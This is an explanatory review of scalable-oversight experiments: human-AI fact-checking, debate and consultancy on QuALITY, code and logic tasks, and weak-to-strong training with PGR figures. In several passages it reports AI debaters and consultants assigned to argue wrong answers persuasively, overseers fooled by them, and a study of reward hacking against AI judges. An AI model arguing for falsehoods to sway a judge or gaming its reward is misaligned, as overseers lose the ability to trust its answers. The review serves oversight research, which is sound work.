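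Research also made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Evidence for any part of the answer may have made people trust its conclusion. Knowing what a system has claimed could bias overseers in the same way before they start checking.

### Combining people and AI

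Later studies mostly test whether people and AI make different mistakes, in which case combining them could beat either alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, their majority vote 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker with web search 87.7%. The AI checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was measured as the share of answers that agreed. Replacing the AI's answer with the human vote on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. On those sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

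Giving people the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, raised the combined score to 91.3%. Adding the reasoning and verdict made people worse on sentences the AI had got wrong. Practice may explain part of the two-point gain to 91.3%, because the same pool of raters gave the assisted ratings later. In a third round, unassisted raters had improved so much that the combined score reached 90.3%, and the search results and quotations no longer helped significantly.

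Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used 416 raters and 3,957 questions related to oversight, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. They used a different upper reference, which is the score a method would get if it picked the right answer whenever either the human vote or the AI had it. With Claude Sonnet as the AI, this score is 78.0%, compared with 62.5% for people and 65.3% for Sonnet. Actual methods for choosing between the two sources scored 0.3 points lower on average than the better source. Methods that only choose between existing answers can't exceed 78.0%, but assisted people could, by solving questions that both the human vote and Sonnet had missed.

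Assistance did not bring people close to the accuracy of the models used for comparison. People who saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet scored 61.7%. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on the rest. A second method, in which Gemini broke questions into parts, showed a similar pattern. The assistants had no web search, while the comparison models had it on two of the eight datasets, so the study may underestimate how much assistance helps on factual questions. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparisons are observational.

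| Study | People alone | AI alone | People and AI | Upper reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY | 48.6 | 66.9 | 76.8 | 93.5, readers without a time limit |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 55 | 75 | 71 | None beyond the answer key |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | 73 | 75 | 73 to 74 | None beyond the answer key |
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6 | 87.7 | 91.3 | None beyond the reference labels |
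| Shi and colleagues, Sonnet | 62.5 | 65.3 | 61.7 | 78.0, perfect choice between sources |

The overall scores don't show how well people do when the AI is wrong, which matters most for oversight. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) took 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence and separated those it got right from those it got wrong. Seeing the AI's two leading answers raised human accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. An AI that was right more often would have made the same assistance look better, even if people caught no more of its errors.

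People do not always defer so readily. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied the review of court cases in which the defendant had not responded. People with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes and generally did better than either people or the AI alone. The study's "amplification multiplier" measures how far assisted people close the gap between unassisted people and the AI. It is similar to PGR, except that the top of the gap is the AI's own performance. People who copied every answer from the AI would close the gap completely, so readers also need the study's separate counts of good and bad reliance.

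### Training on non-experts' feedback

Cotra's design requires training the model, which none of the studies in the table did. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) came closer. Its system asks someone who cannot program a series of small multiple-choice questions to help them specify a website, then writes a requirements document. The score is the share of requirements in a hidden target document that the new document satisfies.

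Before any training, the method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.359 in ordinary conversation to 0.554, which Zhou and colleagues report as a 54% improvement. Google's own coding tool scored 0.464 without asking the user anything, and the method's score is 19% higher than that. With ordinary conversation as the floor and a perfect score as the ceiling, PGR is 0.30.

They then trained the model that asks the questions, penalising it when users replied that they did not care about a question. With GPT-5 writing the documents, the score rose from 0.616 to 0.629. Adding a reward based on the target document, which stands in for expert judgement, raised it to 0.659. Only the first kind of training follows Cotra's rule, but the second can serve as roughly the kind of ceiling she proposed. PGR is again 0.30, though it is noisy because the gap is only 0.043.

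In these training runs, one language model simulated the users and another did the experts' scoring. One hired non-expert tried the untrained version of the system on ten cases, and the documents matched the target better as the conversation went on.

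## Debate experiments on questions about a story the judge cannot read

In Bowman and colleagues' experiment on QuALITY, participants could look at the story for five minutes per question. Debate experiments on the same questions usually don't let the judge see the story, so everything the judge learns about it comes from two debaters, one of whom is defending a wrong answer. Most of these experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now several generations old, so their accuracies are little guide to what debate could achieve today.

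### How a reading test became a test of oversight

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built the *QuALITY* dataset to test whether language models could understand long documents. They hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, who read each text in full and wrote ten multiple-choice questions about it, with four options each. About three quarters of the 381 texts are stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction. The rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction.

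Two groups of annotators then answered every question. Five people had 45 seconds each, enough to skim the text or search it for a keyword. Another three or five read the whole text without a time limit and also judged whether the question had a single best answer. Pang and colleagues kept the 6,737 questions (out of 7,620) that most of the untimed readers found clear and answered the same way. The HARD subset consists of the questions that most of the 45-second readers got wrong, about half of those kept. When new readers took the test without a time limit, their majority vote was right on 97.0% of the easier questions and 89.1% of the HARD ones.

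HARD questions are difficult for people who skim the story, but they may be easy once someone is shown the right passage. Untimed readers thought about 19% of HARD questions needed only a sentence or two of context, so a single well-chosen quotation might be enough to answer those questions.

To turn this into a debate, experimenters usually keep two of the four options, the correct answer and the wrong answer that annotators found most tempting, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Because the stories are fiction, a judge who hasn't read them can't answer from general knowledge. The debaters' advantage is that they can read the story, and they need not be more capable than the judge. Khan and colleagues, for instance, used GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. A human judge could remove the debaters' advantage by reading the story for half an hour.

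An AI judge may already have read the story, since Project Gutenberg's texts are public and probably in the training data of large models. Khan and colleagues could check for this because they also tested their AI judge without help, and it scored 48%, about what guessing would give. A newer model would need the same check.

### One debate, speech by speech

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate between two copies of a trained model about why the family in a short story is travelling together. Debater A has to argue that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and debater B that they hope to make money.

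Debaters A and B each write an opening speech without seeing the other's. A quotes Reba, a member of the family, who expects to build up a community and says "We can have all the babies we want". A argues that this confirms a missionary plan. B quotes Grampa, who boasts that he "made one hundred million dollars out of it" while his relatives wait for him to die. B concludes that the family is travelling for profit.

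Each debater then reads the other's opening and replies. A answers that Grampa's remark was a personal grievance, unrelated to the family's purpose. B answers that Reba was talking about having children, not founding a colony. B also adds a quotation in which Grampa complains that the '23 models "never were any good", and presents it as disappointment with an investment. The judge reads all four speeches and gives a probability that its chosen answer is correct.

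A program checks the quotations. In the version that Khan and colleagues used, debaters put each quotation between tags, the program marks it as verified if it matches the story exactly, and the judge has instructions to trust only verified quotations. The check confirms that the words are in the story, but not that they support the debater's claim. Reba's line doesn't mention missionaries, and a complaint about a vehicle is weak evidence of a profit motive. The judge has to decide what the quotations support without seeing the pages around them. An opponent can help by pointing out that a quotation doesn't show what the other side says it shows.

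### Judges who had the story in front of them

In the earliest of these experiments, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 crowdworkers acted as judges. They could see the story but had only 90 seconds per question. Hired writers had prepared one argument of up to 500 characters for each answer, with one to three supporting snippets from the story. For each judgement, the crowdworkers saw the story alone, the story with the snippets, or the story with both the snippets and the arguments.

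The snippets improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. Accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong option. It was 72.3% to 74.0% with snippets, and 67.7% to 71.7% with snippets and arguments. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments did not help because neither writer had responded to the other.

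Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added counter-arguments, gave judges more time (up to five minutes per judgement), and kept only the better half of the judges from a pilot. Judges, who could abstain, were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% with snippets but no arguments, compared with 72.2% right and 20.7% wrong with arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant, even when the researchers changed the scoring to encourage abstention.

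### Judges who never saw the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge and used much stronger debaters. Of their 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Each speech could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. By the end of an average debate, the judge had seen 3.5% of the story.

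The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one expert replaces the two debaters. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers began collecting consultancies months later than debates, with a partly different set of debaters. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Of the debates they got wrong, 46% involved an honest debater who had not used the evidence well, a mistake that a more skilled debater might avoid.

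When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, and judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was a poor liar, so judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, so testing consultancy with a poor liar makes the method look safer than it is.

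Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained both the debaters and a language model judge. The debaters, versions of Claude 2, each gave one speech without seeing the other's. They were trained with reinforcement learning to persuade the judge, while the judge was trained on the correct answers. The judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A "blind" judge trained on the same questions without any speeches stayed at about 67%. More persuasive debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, so most of the improvement probably came from training the judge.

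Khan and colleagues then found a positive result with AI debaters, which Michael and colleagues had not. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Human judges scored 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy, while GPT-4-Turbo scored 76% and 54% as a judge. The human figures come from 953 judgements on only 47 questions. However, human accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92% across earlier batches with different questions, prompts and debaters, so the result is less likely to be due to a lucky choice of questions.

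They also compared debaters of different strength. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants did.

Choosing the most persuasive of 16 arguments only imitates training, so Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to win debates against copies of itself. The reward was the judge's confidence, and training used no correct answers. Training the debaters raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points, whereas training consultants to persuade the judge produced no such improvement. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, was a more capable model than the debaters, and it was the weaker party only because it could not read the story.

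Kenton and colleagues reused 400 of the QuALITY questions from Khan and colleagues and added other datasets. On the three tasks with a hidden text, judges did better with debate than with consultancy or no help, but worse than when they could read the text. The exception was the weakest judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, which did no better with debate than with no help.

### Which of these results can be compared

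| Study | What the judge saw of the story | Judge | Debate measured against | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | All of it, for 90 seconds | 194 crowdworkers | Same story and snippets without arguments | 68–72 vs 72–74 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | 16 freelancers | Same story and snippets without arguments | 72 vs 75 |
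| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations, 3.5% on average | People from the same group as the debaters | Consultancy | 84 vs 74 |
| Radhakrishnan | Quotations, no set limit | Trained Claude 2 | Trained judge without speeches | 78 vs 67 |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations within 900 words of debate | 21 people | Consultancy; no help | 88 vs 78; 60 |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations within 900 words of debate | GPT-4-Turbo | Consultancy; no help; full story | 76 vs 54; 48; 92.5 |
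| Kenton and colleagues | Quotations | Four language models | Consultancy; no help; full text | Debate second only to full text, except with the weakest judge |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Quotations in four speeches | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | Less trained debaters; three kinds of consultancy | 4 points higher after training |

The closest match is between the human judges of Michael and colleagues and those of Khan and colleagues. Both groups chose between two answers to filtered HARD questions without seeing the story, and both were 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Their absolute accuracy is harder to compare because the procedures differed. Michael and colleagues excluded questions that a sentence or two could settle, let judges decide when to stop and told them the right answer after each session. Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds and gave no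 feedback in the test phase.

Similar accuracies can represent quite different amounts of progress. With debate, Radhakrishnan's AI judge scored 77.7%, from a floor of 67%, and Khan and colleagues' AI judge scored 76%, from a floor of 48%. Using the 92.5% ceiling that Khan and colleagues measured, the PGR would be 0.42 for Radhakrishnan's judge and 0.63 for Khan and colleagues' judge. The floors probably differ partly because Radhakrishnan drew questions at random from the whole dataset, including the easier half.

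The ceiling for human judges is also uncertain, because Khan and colleagues did not test people who could read the story. They cite the 89% accuracy that earlier readers achieved on HARD questions, but expect that figure to be too low because they kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. Their judges achieved 88%. With the floor of 60%, this gives a PGR of 0.97 if the ceiling is 89% and 0.70 if it is 100%.

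The two studies by Parrish and colleagues used the same dataset as the later ones but had little else in common with them. Their judges could search the story, and their baseline included the snippets that both writers had selected, so they tested whether arguments add anything to evidence. In the later studies, debate supplied both the evidence and the arguments, and the baseline judge either had neither or heard from only one side.

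The null results of 2022 and the positive results that followed are therefore compatible. In a test resembling the earlier comparison, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo debaters present only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to quotations lowered its accuracy because the arguments helped the debater with the wrong answer. As Kenton and colleagues point out, verified quotations may contribute more to success on QuALITY than argument does, and a tool that certifies evidence may not exist in the cases that matter. The debaters' rivalry is still relevant, because each side had a reason to find quotations that the other would rather leave out.

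Longer debates did not help. Khan and colleagues got their best results with AI judges after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. If the benefit of debate came mainly from answering an opponent, a second round should have helped more, because simultaneous opening speeches leave no chance to reply.

### Why consultancy is a disputed baseline

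Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. If human raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training may produce a model that argues well for either. To imitate such a model, the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. This even split also gives debate and consultancy the same baseline, since a judge who learns nothing would score 50% in both.

Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant is sometimes forced to argue for a wrong answer, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues agree. It is especially weak when the judge is credulous. If half of 100 consultancies are honest and the judge believes the consultant in 90, the judge can be right at most 60 times, by believing all 50 honest consultants and rejecting 10 of the dishonest ones. Julian Michael says in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in the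 study by Khan and colleagues believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so its accuracy of 54% was not far below the maximum for such a judge.

A judge cannot believe both sides in a debate, so credulity lowers accuracy much less than it does in consultancy. This must explain part of the 22-point difference between debate and consultancy for that judge. The difference for human judges was 10 points.

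Arnesen and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer. They fine-tuned their judge on human verdicts; before that, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time. They also introduced "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a consultant's case for each answer but neither consultant sees the other's case. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so reading both sides seems to account for most of debate's advantage in their experiment. Debate's main remaining advantage was that better debaters made the judge more accurate, while better consultants did not, even in the double format.

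Another alternative is open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer. Kenton and colleagues approximated it by keeping only the consultancies in which the model was assigned the answer it would have chosen. They compared it with open debate, in which one debater defends its preferred answer and an opponent must defend the other. On tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate, which reverses the usual ranking. Accuracy was roughly equal on the other tasks.

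Overall accuracy is misleading here, however, because it depends on how often the AI system is right. Suppose that with open consultancy the judge reaches the right verdict on 95% of questions where the system chose correctly and 20% where it chose wrongly, and that with open debate the figures are 85% and 50%. If the system is right 90% of the time, the judge scores 87.5% with consultancy and 81.5% with debate. If the system is right 60% of the time, the scores are 65% and 71%. In both cases, the judge catches far more of the system's errors with debate. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice in open debate than in open consultancy, and somewhat worse at accepting a right one.

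The appropriate baseline depends on the danger that oversight is meant to address. Assigned consultancy is a reasonable stand-in for a system that will argue for falsehoods whenever doing so benefits it, while open consultancy is closer to a system that is usually right and sometimes sincerely mistaken. Neither baseline shows whether the judge would have done as well alone, and Kenton and colleagues consider improving on the unaided judge a key challenge for later work on debate.

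### Tasks where the judge can see the whole problem

Hiding a text from the judge makes that challenge fairly easy to meet, because without help the judge knows almost nothing about the text. Kenton and colleagues also used five "closed" tasks, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, in which the judge and debaters saw the same question. The debaters, two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, could help the judge only by reasoning better or knowing more.

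Judges again did better with debate than with assigned consultancy. Compared with answering alone, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Effect of debate on closed tasks, compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma was too weak to learn from a debate, and that the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro are of little use for studying oversight because it was judging copies of itself. The two more informative judges benefited only slightly from debate, if at all. Debate gave no significant benefit on a task with images. The researchers suspect that training had prepared the judges to answer questions but not to judge arguments, in which case fine-tuned judges might gain more.

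Some judges failed to use the help they needed even when a debater provided it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged incorrectly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, even though the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's case.

Tests from 2025 gave debate modest support. In the ASD trial by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, debate did slightly better than the judge alone. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared debate with three other oversight games, including one about finding hidden flaws in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given skill gap between overseer and system, but success rates in all four games fell as the system grew stronger.

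*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples. A stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution. Another copy of that model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker judge, who can see the problem and the solution, then labels the solution correct or incorrect. The paper compares this setup with open consultancy, so no model has to defend an answer it rejects.

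Elasky and colleagues measured the judge by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", has an F1 score, which combines how often the judge is right when giving that verdict with the share of cases deserving it that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. It penalises blind trust, which accuracy can reward. If 74% of solutions are right, a judge who accepts every one is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

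| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Share of correct verdicts that the judge had checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
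| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge often summarised the criticism without testing it.

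*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case of each kind. One problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. This occurs when every other node is attached directly to the root, so that the root's subtree has n nodes and each of the n − 1 others has one. Without the critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and suggested trying n = 3 with a total of 3, where the minimum is 5. The judge worked this through and rejected the program.

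In the other case, a program gave a wrong result only for n = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge responded with a table of checks in which it wrongly stated that the program had a special rule for n = 0. It then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general condition. The pairings where debate worked also had the most capable models, so general ability may explain the difference just as well as the critic's advantage does. The size of the benefit also depended on the baseline. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, partly because the original prompt had made the judge reject too many good solutions in consultancy.

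Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, as on QuALITY, and one critique gave nearly all the benefit. Rebuttals may matter more when models train on the judge's verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training on mathematics with an AI judge, tested a judge weakened until it could not solve the problems itself. With one critique, this judge's verdicts were much less reliable than the standard judge's. When the original speaker had an extra turn to reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge had been with the critique alone. The researchers call the evidence for extra turns tentative.

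### Whether success on QuALITY predicted success elsewhere

Two results from the QuALITY experiments also held on other tasks: judges did better with debate than with assigned consultancy, and extra rounds added little at test time. The advantage over consultancy held up best, but consultancy is a disputed baseline. Debate improved AI judges' accuracy over that of an unaided judge by 28 points in the study by Khan and colleagues, but the improvement was small or absent on the closed tasks. On QuALITY, more persuasive debaters also made judges more accurate, while Kenton and colleagues found no clear trend of that kind on closed tasks.

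The QuALITY results carried over to other tasks with a hidden text, so they are not a fluke. They seem to measure how well a judge can get information out of two parties with a stake in the answer. That ability could matter a great deal when an AI system has read far more than any person could, but the results are weaker evidence about a judge who has all the material and cannot follow the reasoning.

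The two conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified help explain why the score transfers so unevenly. Hiding the story almost guarantees that the debaters know something the judge does not, and the quotation tool does much of the checking the judge would otherwise have to do. Code and logic tasks don't automatically meet either condition. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both on a small labelled sample of a new task before relying on debate for it.

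## Experiments in which a weak model trains a strong one

The overseer in a weak-to-strong experiment only supplies training labels. Unlike the judge in a debate, it never questions the strong model or checks its answers. The method relies on the strong model having learned most of what it needs in pretraining, so that the labels only have to convey which task to do. Most of these papers give performance gap recovered (PGR) as a percentage, so 50% here means a PGR of 0.5.

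### The three training runs

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. For each pair of a small and a large model, they first fine-tuned the small model on half of a dataset with the correct labels. The small model then labelled the other half, on most tasks by giving a probability, such as 0.8, that an answer is correct. They fine-tuned one copy of the large model, the student, on those labels, and a fresh copy on correct labels. On separate test questions, the small model's accuracy is the floor, the student's is the result, and the fresh copy's is the ceiling.

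Because the floor is the supervisor's accuracy, PGR doesn't show whether training improved the student. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the problems, the student solves 45% before fine-tuning and 40% after, and the ceiling is 70%. PGR is 40%, even though training lowered the student's accuracy. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that students with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

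They also checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, which nobody could do with a superhuman system. To limit the effect, they tuned the methods for language tasks on smaller models and 8 of the 22 datasets, and held out GPT-4 and about half of the tasks. On language tasks, they used the student's agreement with the weak labels to decide when to stop each training run. Stopping at the point of highest true accuracy would have raised PGR by another 10 percentage points. Because this single decision has such a large effect, it matters whether later studies, including Anthropic's 2026 work with AI agents, used correct answers to make such choices.

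### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task. The first is a set of 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all of which they converted to yes-or-no questions. The second is chess puzzles, in which the model has to find the best next move. The third is reward modelling, in which the model has to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a person preferred. The scores below are from 2023 and come from plain training on the weak labels.

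| Task | Typical PGR | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (median) | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | No clear improvement |

The opposite trends on language tasks and chess are the main reason not to summarise the method with one number. People overseeing a superhuman system would face a very large gap between supervisor and student. Extrapolating from the language tasks suggests that weak labels would work better across such a gap, while extrapolating from chess suggests that they would work worse. Burns and colleagues did not have an established explanation for the difference, or for the poor results on reward modelling, the task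 closest to how developers train chat assistants.

PGR can fall even when larger students play chess no worse than smaller ones. With the smallest supervisors, student accuracy stayed roughly flat as student size increased, while the ceiling kept rising. If the floor is 20% and both a smaller and a larger student score 30%, PGR is 40% for the smaller student with a ceiling of 45%, but only 20% for the larger one with a ceiling of 70%, because the larger student leaves more of its ability unused.

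Even for the language tasks, the paper gives two starting figures for PGR. The introduction gives "about half" for GPT-4, while a later section gives a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Both passages report an improvement to nearly 80%, so the improved method either more than tripled PGR or raised it by a little more than half, depending on the starting figure.

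### The confidence loss

The improvement came from an auxiliary confidence loss, an extra term in training that rewards the student for trusting its own confident predictions. It amounts to replacing each weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own verdict

The student's verdict is 1 if its probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold is set for each batch so that half the examples get a 1. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

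Suppose the weak label gives an answer a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.7, which is above the threshold. Plain training would pull the student's probability down towards 0.4. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.85, so training raises it instead. This helps when the student is right and the supervisor is wrong, but it would equally reinforce a confident mistake. Burns and colleagues found that the loss reduced agreement with the supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong.

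The loss made smaller students slightly worse, and the researchers found no method that worked on all three kinds of task. Using intermediate models, each labelling data for the next larger one, helped on chess but made little difference on language tasks and none on reward modelling. Extra training on the text of ChatGPT's answers raised PGR on reward modelling by 10 to 20 percentage points. To reach a PGR of 30% to 40%, Burns and colleagues also had to use the correct answers to decide when to stop training, which they describe as cheating.

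Two of their side experiments suggest that PGR depends heavily on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. In one, they built sets of labels that were equally accurate but had errors in different places, such as on random questions or on the longest ones. PGR varied widely between these sets. A student can easily average away random errors, but it can also easily learn errors that follow a simple rule.

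In the other, they added the supervisor's verdict to every question and asked the student what it thought, which made copying the supervisor trivial. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The high scores on language tasks therefore depended on the students having some difficulty predicting the supervisor's mistakes. A superhuman model trained on human writing might not have that difficulty.

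### A replication with open models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiments with openly available models. Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets, most of them from the original study. On four datasets, all three models were nearly perfect, which left no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21. As in the original language experiments, the researchers used weak labels to decide when to stop training.

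However, EleutherAI calculated PGR from ROC AUC rather than accuracy. ROC AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Because it depends only on the ranking, a model that gives every answer a probability above 0.5 can have a perfect AUC and an accuracy of 50%. These PGRs are therefore not directly comparable with those of Burns and colleagues.

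The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the original experiments, Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit with models of roughly this size. EleutherAI's other attempts to improve on plain training mostly failed. These included having the strong model relabel its own training data and removing labels that looked wrong given the model's internal activations.

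EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, the ceiling used to calculate PGR is too high. Burns and colleagues intended it to represent what the strong model already knows, but a model trained on thousands of correct labels can also learn new things from them. A student that revealed all its prior knowledge would then still score below 100%, and better elicitation could not close the remaining gap.

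### Scores above 100%

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, moved from yes-or-no questions to mathematics problems with written solutions. Their score is the share of problems solved in GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and MATH, which is harder. Training has two stages:

1. The weak model writes ten solutions to each problem. If enough of them reach the same answer, the problem and its answer go into the training set. The strong model trains on this set.
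2. The discarded problems tend to be the hard ones, so the newly trained strong model tries them, and the researchers keep the answers it gives consistently. A fresh copy of the strong model then trains on both sets.

| Models and test | Floor | Plain training | Both stages | Ceiling | PGR, plain | PGR, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8 | 75.2 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 7% | 121% |
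| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 | 35.2 | 33.2 | 36% | 121% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4 | 62.4 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 51% | 90% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 | 21.8 | 19.6 | 66% | 127% |

Three of the four scores are above 100%, meaning that the student did better than the ceiling model, which was trained on correct solutions. This is possible because the student, unlike the ceiling model, had a second stage of training on answers that the strong model reached repeatedly, which are probably more accurate than its single attempts. The style of the solutions may matter too. On GSM8K, when the weak model supplied answers without working, the student scored 13.6%, below its supervisor's 14.6%.

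The margins over the ceiling are small, though. On MATH, they amount to 10 or 11 of the 500 test problems. The scores in the table are also the best from many combinations of thresholds for how consistent an answer has to be. For Llama 3 on MATH, 15 combinations gave PGRs from 34% to 121%, with a median of 91%. Shi and colleagues report results for all the combinations on the test problems and describe no separate validation set for choosing between them, so the choice effectively depended on the correct answers.

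The paper also retests the DeepSeek models on 5,000 MATH problems. Of the ten two-stage combinations, six scored above 100% on the small test and three did so on the large one. The best combination from the small test fell from 127% to 107%. The method seems to reach the ceiling on this task, but most of its margin above the ceiling comes from noise and selection.

The floor also differed from the original design. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the task, while Shi and colleagues used chat models that their developers had already trained extensively to follow instructions. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, the supervisor's accuracy was already within 6 points of the ceiling, so each extra point of accuracy raised PGR by 18 percentage points.

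### Using weak labels only where they are needed

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* is based on the idea that a strong model should not learn from weak labels on questions it can already answer. The strong model learns to estimate the probability that it can answer a question. If the probability is above 0.8, it trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

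The strong model learns to classify which questions it can answer correctly by training on questions with correct answers from ARC, a separate set of science questions. Its training therefore uses no correct labels from the target task. An ablation study gives PGR with and without this knowledge classifier. Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-14B, and the score was accuracy on yes-or-no questions.

| Dataset | Plain training | Label adjustment only | Full method |
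|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 45% | 63% | 71% |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| CosmosQA (common-sense reading) | 21% | 21% | 45% |

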